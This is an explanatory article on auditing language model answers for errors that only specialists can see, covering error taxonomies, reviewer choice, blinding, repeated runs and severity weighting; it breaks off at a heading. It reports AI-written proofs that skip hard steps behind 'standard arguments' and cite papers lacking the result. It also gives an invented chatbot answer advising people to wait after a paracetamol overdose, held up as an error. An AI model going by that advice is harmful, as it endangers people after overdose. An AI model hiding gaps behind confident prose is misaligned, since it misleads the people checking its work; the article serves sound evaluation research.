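# Finding the errors in language model answers that only a specialist can see

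## What makes an error visible only to a specialist

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, and some of what they write is wrong. Many of the mistakes are easy to catch, such as a citation to page 13 of an article that has no page 13. Other mistakes look right to an educated reader, even after a web search, and only someone who knows the field will notice them. Finding those takes an audit, a planned check of a sample of model answers that should produce a list of errors and an estimate of how common they are.

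*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example from NASA's Langley Research Center. Scientists questioned a language model about papers they had written. One question was how engineers had done the shake-down testing of a microphone array, the trial run before regular use. The model gave a place and a year, and said that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing and that the sensors had gone through extremes of temperature and humidity.

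The answer reads like a competent summary, and the specialist called it "accurate but incomplete". It omitted the primary shake-down test, which came first, and most of the lessons for improving the array had come from the testing it left out. The specialist therefore marked both a gap and an error of chronology. A model developer on the same team marked the same answer "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". The developer noticed that something was missing, which many readers would not, but didn't notice that the answer had the sequence of tests wrong.

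The study tested Mixtral, a small open model that was already old, so its error count is weak evidence of how many errors current systems make, but the kind of error it made carries over to them.

### What counts as a specialist error

A specialist error is a mistake that a specialist in the field would find but a careful non-specialist with ordinary search tools probably would not. Whether a mistake fits this definition depends on who is checking and what tools they have. The same wrong answer can be obvious to one person and invisible to another, and anyone with a better search tool may now be able to find a mistake that took a specialist to find in 2023.

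Errors that anyone can find by looking something up are outside the definition, even when specialists miss them. In the NASA study, for example, the model referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and to table 19 of a paper with four tables. When ten further scientists checked answers about their own papers, only one set out to verify the citations. Several others found invented citations after the researchers gave them a checklist built from the study's error taxonomy (a fixed list of error types). They had missed these errors because they hadn't looked, not because they lacked knowledge, so the remedy is a checklist or a program rather than a better-qualified reader.

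Some questions have no settled answer even among specialists. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) contrasts voter registration in Arizona, where the law sets a single correct answer, with medical diagnosis, where there is often no single conclusion before tests and treatment. When specialists disagree, a model can take one side without being wrong, but it makes an error if it presents the question as settled.

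That last kind of mistake belongs to both categories, and it matters a great deal in philosophy. Suppose an argument relies, in half a sentence, on the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. Most readers will accept this without question. A moral philosopher knows that some colleagues reject the principle and which cases they bring against it, and so sees that the argument needs a defence at that point.

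### Why a search does not find them

Some of what specialists know is not written down anywhere a search would reach, or not in a form that answers the question. When Norman and colleagues collected reference answers to 64 questions about medicine and election procedure, their physician cited nothing. Pressed to name a source, he replied "med school". Doctors learn the justifications in training and absorb them over years of practice. The team's automatic measures rated his answers as considerably more "hallucinated" (the usual word for made-up content) than those from GPT-3.5, mainly because he made more factual claims per answer. He also scored zero for references to evidence. The comparison involved only one physician and a long-superseded model, but the fault lay in the measures. A checker who treats citations as the sign of truth will mark down an expert who is right but cites nothing.

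Spotting other errors requires knowing what people in a field take a term or method to imply. One of the engineers in the NASA study asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation". The system engages only in a crash, which an engineer would not call nominal operation, so the question had a false premise that the model's answer missed. Looking up either term would not have helped a lay reader much, because the error lies in combining them.

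Specialists know which test conditions should be reported with a measurement. When asked how engineers had characterised the microphones' performance, the model correctly listed sensitivity, frequency response, distortion and noise floor. It left out the frequency and sound pressure level of the sensitivity calibration, the equipment used for the frequency response and the conditions of the noise measurement. The specialists considered the answer misleading because the sensitivity of the measures varies with those specifications. A layman would see them as minor details.

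Long reasoning also hides errors because each step can look fine when read alone. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions nobody has yet published. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 expert referees graded 39 proofs that four systems had written for ten problems. Seven of the problems received at least one proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. In the other proofs, the referees repeatedly found that the systems had treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Sometimes the systems wrote that a key claim follows from "standard arguments", and sometimes they cited a paper that does not contain the result.

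A conscientious reader from outside the field will accept line after line of the proof, because most are routine and most are correct. To see the hole, the reader has to know in advance which step is the difficult one. The empty reference is an intermediate case, because anyone can open the cited paper, but only someone who understands the theorem can see that the paper doesn't contain it.

Even the people who run the models can mistake a wrong answer for a correct one. After the project's first round, in February 2026, Scientific American described most of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense", and experts soon questioned solutions that had at first looked credible. OpenAI put forward attempts at all ten problems. After expert feedback, the company said at least five were likely to be correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one in which it had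 been confident turned out to be wrong.

### The GPQA experiment

The best-known evidence that time and web access do not make up for missing expertise comes from GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a science test released in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option multiple-choice questions. Two other specialists in the same field and three skilled people from outside it then tried each question. The outsiders spent over 35 minutes per question on average and could earn large bonuses for correct answers, according to a post by one of the test's makers on an NYU site.

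*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a test in which non-specialists with unrestricted web access answered 34% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%. Specialists answered 65% correctly.

The NYU post partly explains why agreement was only 65%. The makers read all the specialists' responses and found that in a quarter of the cases where a specialist had disagreed with the question's author, the specialist later described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to about 74%. Up to 26% of the questions may therefore have been faulty, though some of the remaining disagreements will be mistakes the specialists didn't notice. These figures cover the full set of questions. Most people now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the makers picked partly because specialists got them right and most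 outsiders got them wrong, so comparing the two groups on Diamond would be circular.

The experiment measured how well non-specialists answer questions, but an audit depends on how well they check answers, which can be different. They might be better at spotting a bad answer than at producing a good one, because a finished answer contains names and claims they can look up. But a model's wrong answer comes with a fluent argument, which the options in GPQA did not have. The result does show that, for questions of this kind, capable and motivated outsiders could not find an answer on the web in half an hour and recognise it as correct.

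GPQA is now obsolete as a test of models. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (2026). The top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models (*GPQA Diamond*). Further gains near the top of the scale may only mean that a model has become better at predicting the question writers' mistakes, as the NYU post points out.

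GPT-5.2 scored 92% on multiple-choice questions but only 25% on the open-ended research tasks in *FrontierScience*. The gap has very likely narrowed over the several model generations since, but it shows that a multiple-choice score can be a poor guide to how well a model does longer work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends moving to outputs that are hard to grade. A specialist has to read these answers because they can't simply be marked.

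### Measuring a checker

A good checker has a high detection rate and few false alarms. The detection rate is the share of errors that the checker finds, and a false alarm is a sound passage that it marks as an error. In the example below, whose counts are invented, three checkers each read the same 200 passages from model answers, 20 with an error and 180 without. The checkers are a non-specialist, a specialist and a model judge, which is a language model that grades or criticises answers.

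| Checker | Errors found (of 20) | Detection rate | False alarms (of 180) | Marks that point to a real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specialist | 6 | 30% | 9 | 6 of 15 |
| Specialist | 15 | 75% | 9 | 15 of 24 |
| Model judge | 15 | 75% | 45 | 15 of 60 |

The specialist and the model judge have the same detection rate here, but someone has to sort through 60 marks to find the 15 errors the judge caught, compared with 24 marks for the specialist. A checker who marked every passage would have a detection rate of 100%, but the marks wouldn't help anyone find the errors.

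To fill in such a table, one has to know that there are 20 errors. For a test like GPQA, researchers can count the errors using the answer key, to the extent that the key is correct. Where no key exists, they can plant mistakes in a text. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with model-written explanations of everyday moral judgments. Each of 800 online workers read one explanation and said whether its reasoning contained an error. Readers caught planted contradictions 69% of the time, invented details 66% of the time, and the removal of a critical premise or step 39% of the time.

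The 39% probably overstates how often readers noticed omissions. Readers also reported an error in 15.5% of the explanations that had none, and they didn't have to say where the error was, so some of their successes on omissions were probably false alarms on texts that happened to be flawed. These scenarios also required no special knowledge. Omissions are harder to spot than contradictions because there is nothing on the page to point at, and the model judges in the study also had the most trouble with them. In a specialist field, readers have the further problem of not knowing what should have been there, as happened with the microphone array.

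### What happens as models improve

As models improve, the easy errors tend to disappear first. Suppose that, in the invented table, 8 of the 20 errors are wrong dates and misquoted figures, and that these include all six that the non-specialist found. If a new model stops making those eight, 12 errors remain. The non-specialist's detection rate drops from 30% to zero, and the answers now look free of errors to them.

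No study described here followed the same kinds of error through successive models, so this is partly an inference, though a fair amount of evidence supports it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues judge that programs could catch many invented citations, non-existent tables and wrong symbols, but that a missed main point or a misread question is hard to detect automatically. The First Proof referees found the routine work careful but the hard steps thin. Easy errors do not disappear entirely, however. Three of the four First Proof systems were university-built programs that tried to check their own citations, and the referees still saw many citation failures.

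Good prose makes the remaining errors harder to see. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent, well-structured answers led evaluators to fill in gaps themselves and to treat speculative claims as reasonable elaboration. Tone also had an effect in the experiment by Park and colleagues, where 50% of readers reported an error when the explanation used hedged wording and 41% when it used confident wording, with the reasoning unchanged. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, lay participants showed notable agreement with some of the inaccurate advice.

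Specialists can still see many of the errors that models make. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of explanatory reasoning in chemistry, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions. They averaged 73.3%, or about 160 wrong answers each. GPT-5.4 made 140 errors, but 125 of them were on questions that at least five of the eight chemists had answered correctly. A model can therefore be more accurate than the average specialist and still make mistakes that most of the panel would have avoided. This doesn't mean the model fails especially where chemists agree, because on 94% of all the questions a majority of the chemists had the right answer. One of the eight scored 94.1% on questions from his own domain, so the choice of chemist to check the answers matters a good deal.

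## Choosing the questions, the answers and the reviewers

An audit's findings depend heavily on decisions the auditor makes before anyone reads an answer. The first is where to get the questions, because an error can only turn up if someone asks a question that provokes it.

### Who writes the questions

One option is to have specialists ask about their own field. For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and accepted those with formal education in a field and at least three years of work in it. Each person wrote five questions that had come up at work or that they were curious about. At least two had to describe a hypothetical scenario, and the team asked for technical questions that no single web page would fully answer. The same people then checked language models' answers to their own questions.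 The study produced 2,177 questions in 32 fields. The paper reports 524 question writers but 484 participants overall, probably because about 8% of the writers never checked an answer.

A typical question gives the depth and spread of a 48-year-old woman's oesophageal cancer and asks for its stage and the possible treatments. The person who wrote it knew which details determine the stage, and therefore what to check in the answer. The question writers labelled only 444 questions, about a fifth, as having a single unambiguous answer, so an answer key would have been little help with most of the others.

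The weakness of this design is that specialists use the right terms, supply the details that matter and avoid false premises, so the audit will rarely show how a model handles a muddled question from a layperson. Specialists probably also prefer questions they already know how to check. Malaviya and colleagues wanted to imitate real use, but had no access to records of what specialists ask.

A smaller survey, *Credible Without Credit* (Peskoff and Stewart, 2023), asked ten specialists in fields from quantum information to ballroom dance for five common and five niche questions each. The opera specialist asked which version of *Tannhäuser* is best and why Rossini stopped composing operas at 37. Asking both kinds of question shows an auditor whether answers get worse as the subject becomes more specialised. In this survey, answers to the niche questions scored only 0.16 points lower for accuracy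 on a five-point scale. The survey tested ChatGPT and YouChat as they stood in early 2023, so the scores are of historical interest, but splitting the questions this way takes almost no extra effort and works with any model.

### When the reviewer wrote the paper

The NASA scientists who questioned a model about their own papers knew the subject even better. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea by having AI agents attempt the research itself, rather than answer questions about a paper. The study took the main research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when incoming data no longer resemble the data a model was given. An AI agent, a model that works through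 a long task with tools, got six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

The two reviewers scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the data paper 1 ("Strong Reject"). In the personas paper, the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied, barely justified its small training set and used a measure that might be circular. In the data paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen also wrote that the work largely repeated two earlier papers. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, but they were impressed by the literature review and said the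 agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

A reviewer has to know the literature to notice that a paper repeats earlier work, and these reviewers had spent months on the question. They could also judge how much progress the agent had made towards an answer, which a conference referee with a few hours might not be able to do.

Reviewers who have already answered a question may also be biased, treating their own approach as the standard and marking down a reasonable alternative. The reviewers here also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had co-authored the evaluation. Some of its lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this. Bias could have decided the outcome for a borderline paper, but it probably didn't here, because an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a review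 form raised many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance.

The same problem is worse in philosophy. If a model critiques a philosopher's published position, the philosopher will see at once if the critique misstates it, but is a poor judge of whether the objection succeeds. It makes sense to ask the philosopher only whether the position is stated correctly, and to have a specialist with no stake in the argument judge the objection.

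### Sampling from real use

An audit meant to show how often users get wrong answers has to start from the questions users ask. Liu and colleagues used common Google searches and questions from Reddit in their 2023 audit of search chatbots, which Peskoff and Stewart summarise. But their checkers were 34 crowd workers, who would miss most specialist errors.

Real questions come with all the vagueness and false premises that specialists' questions lack. But most are routine, so a plain random sample would use up the specialists' time on answers that almost anyone could check. The usual solution is to sort the questions into groups, draw a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of the group. In this invented example, a company has a log of 10,000 questions:

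| Kind of question | In the log | Answers reviewed | Answers with a specialist error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 100 | 3 |
| Specialised | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |

The reviewers found errors in 33 of 200 answers, or 16.5%. This overstates the error rate for the log, because half of the answers they read were specialised, compared with only a tenth of the log. Weighting the error rates for specialised answers (30%) and other answers (3%) by their shares of the log gives an estimate of 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.7%.

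Weighting cannot produce an error rate from a sample chosen because models fail on it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduces Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the test's makers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly, which explains why the first scores were so low. Filtering this way is good for collecting errors, as is picking answers on which model judges disagree, but an auditor who also wants an error rate needs a second, separate sample.

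The choice of answers also affects which errors reviewers can find. Malaviya and colleagues left out cases where a system declined to answer, which one of their six systems did 38% of the time. They also limited answers to ten sentences, and the average answer had fewer than six. This kept the work manageable, but a sample of such short answers cannot show the errors that are hard to spot in a long chain of reasoning.

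### How narrow a field, and how many reviewers

In Peskoff and Stewart's survey, ChatGPT stated that the American Thyroid Association recommends a biopsy for thyroid nodules larger than one centimetre. The specialist objected that the association makes no such blanket recommendation. A toxicologist noticed that another answer listed the causes of anion gap acidosis when the question was about non-anion gap acidosis. A doctor in another specialty might well have missed either error. In *ChemExplain*, one chemist did far better in his own domain than the panel did overall.

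Reviewers who check answers to their own questions usually know the subject well enough, so Malaviya and colleagues could treat all of medicine as one field. An auditor who gives reviewers someone else's questions has to match the questions to the reviewers' expertise, and this often goes wrong. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI conferences rely on software to match papers to reviewers, and that many reviews come from people who don't know the topic.

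A reasonable test of a reviewer is whether they have read the literature in which the error would be visible. If an argument depends on whether people can have duties they are unable to fulfil, the reviewer should be someone who follows that debate. A philosopher of physics may be no better placed to judge it than a well-read lawyer. Reviewers should be able to decline a question, and should record how close it is to their own work. But a narrow field has few specialists, and they may all be on the same side of its disputes. If the question is contested, it's worth looking for a reviewer from each side.

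One reviewer per answer is rarely enough. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews evidence from education. In one study, 28 graders of computing work used the same rubric but showed almost no agreement with each other, or even with their own earlier marks. In a British medical examination, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. These were all overall verdicts, and reviewers may agree more often when asked whether a particular sentence is false.

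With only one reviewer per field, the auditor can't tell whether a low score is due to a bad answer or a strict reviewer. Peskoff and Stewart's neuroscientist gave 4 out of 5 for accuracy to an answer that failed to convey a long-standing controversy, while their toxicologist gave 3 to one that was definite about something "not totally agreed upon". The two answers have much the same fault, and it is the one that matters most in philosophy. Malaviya and colleagues also had one specialist per answer, but they rechecked 60 questions in each of two fields and agreed with over 85% of the judgments on most points. They were checking existing labels, though, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling afresh.

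Additional reviewers also find more errors. If each reviewer independently finds 60% of them, two will find 84% and three about 94%. The real gain will be smaller, because the errors that one specialist misses are often hard for the next one to find. Two independent reviewers for every answer is a sensible minimum. If the budget doesn't allow it, a second reviewer can read a random subset, and the first reviewer can judge a few answers again some weeks later to see whether the verdicts are the same.

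### Hiding where an answer came from

A reviewer who knows which system wrote an answer, or that a system wrote it at all, may read it more harshly or more generously. The remedy is to remove names, mix answers from several models and, ideally, include some by human specialists. Reviewers should also work without seeing one another's marks. The order in which they see the answers matters too. Peskoff and Stewart alternated which system each specialist rated first.

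Removing the name often doesn't hide the source, because reviewers can recognise the style. One of the agent papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no figures in its main text, while the original authors' paper had 15. It cited 16 works, and theirs cited 52. Its reviewer, David Africa, described the prose as "dense and heavily hedged". Anyone who had seen a few such papers would have guessed that an agent wrote it. Human answers can be just as recognisable. For example, the physician in the study by Norman and colleagues cited no sources.

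The auditor can make layout, length and reference style uniform. Rewriting the prose is riskier, because an editor may fix or introduce errors, and because hedges are part of what an answer claims. Deleting "arguably" before a disputed premise, for example, turns a fair statement into a mistake. It is better to leave the wording alone and ask reviewers, once they finish marking, who they think wrote each answer. If they guess right far more often than chance, the blinding has failed, but the auditor can still check whether they were harsher on answers they thought a machine wrote.

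The questions also need protection, since published ones may have been in a model's training data. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished research for this reason. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a trial of cryptographically secure environments, intended to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. These environments don't address reviewers' prejudices, which need the simpler precautions above.

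### Time, pay and records

Peskoff and Stewart's specialists each spent about an hour writing ten questions and rating twenty answers. That left under three minutes per answer, which is enough time to notice that an answer confuses two dances but not to check a reference. The neuroscientist rated one answer completely accurate although the journal article it named seems not to exist. In the larger study, specialists rated just over half of the claims "definitely correct", and Malaviya and colleagues suggest that many were reluctant to choose that rating because they had too little time to be sure.

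Kirgis and colleagues could study only two research papers written by agents because grading each one took days. An auditor with 120 hours of specialist time could get 2,400 three-minute readings, 120 one-hour readings, or five reviews of three working days each. For multi-step arguments, an hour is a more realistic starting point than three minutes, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the argument before looking for the weak premise.

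Pay also affects how reviewers work. Peskoff and Stewart relied on unpaid acquaintances, which is fine for a pilot but hard to scale up, and people who volunteer may be unusually interested in the technology. Paying per answer encourages reviewers to rush, and paying per error found encourages them to raise false alarms. An hourly rate avoids both problems, and a few planted errors will show whether reviewers are reading carefully.

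The auditor should also keep a full record of how each answer was produced: the exact model version, the date, the prompt, any hidden instructions, the tools, and how much reasoning the model was allowed. The model's name alone is not enough. When Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 with its reasoning switched off, it skimmed the literature and wrote so badly that they didn't show the authors the results. They also recorded each time they intervened, including a 24-hour extension and a request to rewrite the papers more readably. Without that record, readers would think the agent had written that clearly without being asked.

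The record should also include discarded attempts. A developer who generates many papers and reports only those a conference accepted has shown very little about how reliable the system is. The auditor should save any web pages that the answers cite, since links break. Even a careful record has limits when the system is a commercial chatbot, because its maker can change how it works without notice.

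### Asking the same question more than once

A language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. If a model gets 97 out of 100 questions right in a single run, it may always get the same three wrong and the rest right, or it may have a 3% chance of failing on any question. A single run can't distinguish these cases. If each question is asked four times, the first model would still fail on only three questions, but the second would fail at least once on about 11, because its chance of getting a given question right all four times is 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

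For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants, and put them to 18 models. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group. With several tries, all five succeeded at least once in every group, so they could answer such questions, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

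These percentages don't apply to specialist questions. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But there is no reason to think that models are more consistent on hard questions than on easy ones, so a specialist audit needs repeated runs at least as much as an audit of easy questions does.

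Repeating the same questions over several weeks can reveal inconsistent answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers by hand. For many of the questions, most answers were accurate. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Some also presented outdated figures as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

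When an answer changes from one day to the next, the cause may be chance, an update to the model or a new page on the web. Asking the same questions several times on one day shows how much of the variation is chance, and repeating them some weeks later shows what has changed since. Varying the wording also helps, because users phrase the same question differently.

Specialists don't need to read all five runs of each question. Before anyone has looked at the answers, the auditor can pick one run at random for full review. A non-specialist or a program can then check whether the other four reach the same conclusion, and the specialist reads any that differ. The error rate should still come from the randomly chosen runs, since the specialist reads the others only when their conclusions differ.

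Runs can agree and still be wrong. If the books and articles a model was trained on nearly always present a disputed premise as obvious, the model may well do the same in all five runs, and the specialist has to catch it in the one they read.

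## Marking, classifying and weighting errors

Reviewers need to record each error separately, so that a second specialist can check each judgment and the auditor can count the errors. A verdict such as "mostly right, with some problems" is of little use in an audit, because nobody else can check it.

### How to mark an error

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to take paracetamol for a headache and gets this invented answer:

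> Paracetamol relieves headaches mainly by reducing inflammation. Adults can take 500 mg to 1 g at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than 4 g in 24 hours. Don't combine it with other products that contain paracetamol. If you take too much but feel well, you can wait to see whether symptoms develop. Get urgent help for a sudden, severe headache.

The reviewer first splits the answer into claims. The second sentence contains three (the dose, the interval and the daily maximum), and any of them could be wrong while the others are right. A list of claims also lets the reviewer separate those they judged sound from those they skipped or couldn't judge. The 71 specialists who reviewed the tasks and marking criteria for *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, had to record gaps in their expertise or evidence, and the organisers did not treat those gaps as approval.

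Next, the reviewer marks the smallest passage that contains the fault, here "you can wait to see whether symptoms develop". They write the correct version, "get medical help at once, even if you feel well", and explain that people can feel fine for a day after a dangerous overdose, but the antidote works best within about eight hours. They cite a source, such as a poisoning guideline, then assign the error a type (wrong advice) and a severity (major).

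This example is simple because anyone could look the error up. The written reason matters most when only a specialist can see the error, because it gives a second specialist something to test. The second specialist can check whether symptoms are delayed, or whether the guideline covers this case, and may conclude that the first reviewer misread the sentence. Reviewers who know something from practice and can't name a source should say so and explain their reason more fully.

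A reviewer's written reason can pinpoint an error that a low score alone would not locate. For *FinAutoRubric* (2026), analysts compared marking schemes for financial questions. One scheme, written by an expert, contained a wrong figure for Tesla's car sales in the fourth quarter of 2024. An analyst identified it as the third-quarter figure, which anyone with the company's accounts can confirm in a few minutes.

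Even careful reviewers rarely mark exactly the same words. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between human reviewers' marks was at most 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical marks. It was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Numbering the claims beforehand partly avoids this problem, because two reviewers who underline different words in claim 6 have still marked the same claim.

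### The NASA and Minnesota taxonomy

Reviewers need a taxonomy to classify errors by type. Martin-Boyle and colleagues, at the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center, built theirs from specialists' comments. Three NASA specialists with 15 to 40 years of research experience worked with a model developer and a researcher in human-computer interaction. Two of the specialists asked a model 68 questions about nine papers they had written, and commented on every answer. The third only helped classify the errors, so that the group included a specialist who had not written any of the questions.

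The specialists and the developer labelled the comments with 49 different labels. Of these, 20 were shared, 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the specialists. The developer's labels were mostly about whether the model had extracted information from the paper, whereas the specialists often noted that an answer would mislead a reader. The team later dropped "misleading" as an error type because almost any error can mislead. The label describes an error's effect, which belongs under severity.

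The final taxonomy has 20 error patterns in seven categories:

| Category | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | The model reported differences between test results of up to 16%, when the paper's range was 1% to 14%. |
| Hallucination | It expanded "BVI", which stands for blade vortex interaction, as "Boundary Value Problem". |
| Incomplete answer | Asked for the main limitations of a satellite model, it left out the exponential growth in the number of satellite combinations. |
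| Question interpretation | Asked how diffractive optics are made, it described their properties and uses. |
| Synthesis issue | Asked about four papers, it described "a central theme in all three papers". |
| Formatting issue | Asked for a paper's main technical proposition, it added the justification and the impact. |
| System failure | It answered that a paper did not state the microphone architecture, which was the subject of the whole paper. |

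The taxonomy separates incorrect answers from incomplete ones because they need different remedies. A developer might correct wrong numbers by checking them against the source, and fill gaps by prompting the model for more detail. Misread questions are easy to miss because every sentence in the answer can be true. The optics specialist commented, "None of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked".

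To test the taxonomy, the team recruited ten more scientists at the same NASA centre. Each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers, then commented aloud while reading the answers for the first time. Afterwards they went through a checklist of more than 30 questions based on the taxonomy. The table shows how many of the ten reported some of the errors at each stage.

| Error | Unprompted | With the checklist |
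|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right in outline, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

All ten scientists noticed incorrect and incomplete answers without help. One spotted an invented citation only because their own name was wrong in it. The count of eight in the last row may be too high, since Martin-Boyle and colleagues name only five of these scientists in their text. With the checklist, a few also found subtler problems, such as a gap in a timeline.

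The evidence that the checklist helped is limited. All ten participants read the answers freely before using the checklist, so a second reading alone might have turned up some of the extra errors. The table counts people rather than errors, and nobody knew how many errors the answers contained, so the study can't provide a detection rate. It also didn't measure false alarms. The participants were all volunteers from science and engineering, and the small model they tested couldn't read figures, which caused some of the failures.

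The list was also incomplete. Three kinds of invention (false equations, technical claims and background knowledge) came up only in work with the second group of scientists. Martin-Boyle and colleagues expect other fields to need their own types, and suggest "anachronistic interpretations" for the humanities. Philosophy would need a type for contested premises presented as settled, which none of the 20 patterns describes.

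The scientists found the long checklist tiring, so an auditor might keep only the questions about things that reviewers tend to overlook.

### Weighting errors by severity

Counting errors gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a fatal dose. The best-known system that machine translation researchers use to address this problem is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of European Union projects between 2012 and 2018. It is a large catalogue of error types from which each project picks the ones it needs. Reviewers mark the faulty words and give each error a type and a severity.

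The weights in common use come from a Google study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). A major error, which could mislead the reader, adds 5 points to a passage's score, and a minor one adds 1. Minor punctuation errors add 0.1, but a missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", counts as major. Matters of taste add nothing. A passage too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors scores 25. For example, a passage with one major mistranslation and two clumsy phrases scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and a perfect one scores 0.

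Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, with minor errors counting as 1, and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They chose it for statistical reasons, so it doesn't mean that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one. The general MQM guidelines suggest 10 for a major error and 100 for a critical one. The choice of weights can change which answer looks better. An answer with one major error gets a lower penalty than an answer with six minor errors under Freitag and colleagues' weights (5 points against 6), but a higher one under the MQM guidelines (10 against 6). An auditor should publish the number of errors at each severity so that readers can apply their own weights.

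The same study is remembered for showing how much the choice of reviewers matters. It re-examined translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. In the Chinese-to-English contest, crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine entries. Professional translators who marked errors ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation. In the English-to-German contest, the original judges, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked a free human paraphrase last of ten, and the professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. The Chinese-to-English crowd workers had also compared each entry with a reference translation rather than the Chinese original, so expertise was not the only difference between them and the professionals.

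The systems in that study are long obsolete, but another of its results is still useful for an audit. A separate group of professionals scored each passage from 0 to 6 without marking errors, and their overall ranking was mostly the same. So the better ranking came mainly from the reviewers' expertise, and the marking added the location and type of each error.

Error counts also varied widely in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), a study of English-to-Russian translation. Its 13 professional translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage and marked 4.66 errors per passage, while reviewers in the 2024 WMT competition spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. A third group took 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34. This group used nearly the same instructions as the competition but had stronger English than the competition required of its reviewers.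 Some of the additional marks may be false alarms, since there was no answer key. But a seven-fold difference is so large that an error count means little unless the auditor also reports who marked the errors and how long they took.

The professionals' marks also show how much a translation's rank depends on the scoring formula. Popov and colleagues asked them to rate the severity of errors from 1 to 5 and to give overall scores for accuracy and fluency. The human translation came first on the average of the two overall scores, second on the sum of the severities, and third when the team converted the severities to MQM's major and minor errors. The leading machine translations were more accurate but less fluent than the human one. The MQM formula gives more weight to accuracy, which is probably the right priority for an audit of factual answers.

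Some errors are so serious that nothing else in the answer should make up for them. Freitag and colleagues left out a "critical" level because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the translation. An auditor usually knows what the answers are for and can define the level accordingly. The *OfficeTown* definition, a failure that makes the work essentially invalid or unusable, is a reasonable starting point.

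*DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write software documentation, caps the total score for such failures. It weights all criteria equally in the average because its reviewers could not agree on how to rank the less serious ones. Some cared more about style and others about completeness. A cap is also easier to explain than an elaborate set of weights. For example, an answer that contains dangerous advice can't score above, say, 20%, however good the rest is.

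### Rubrics written in advance

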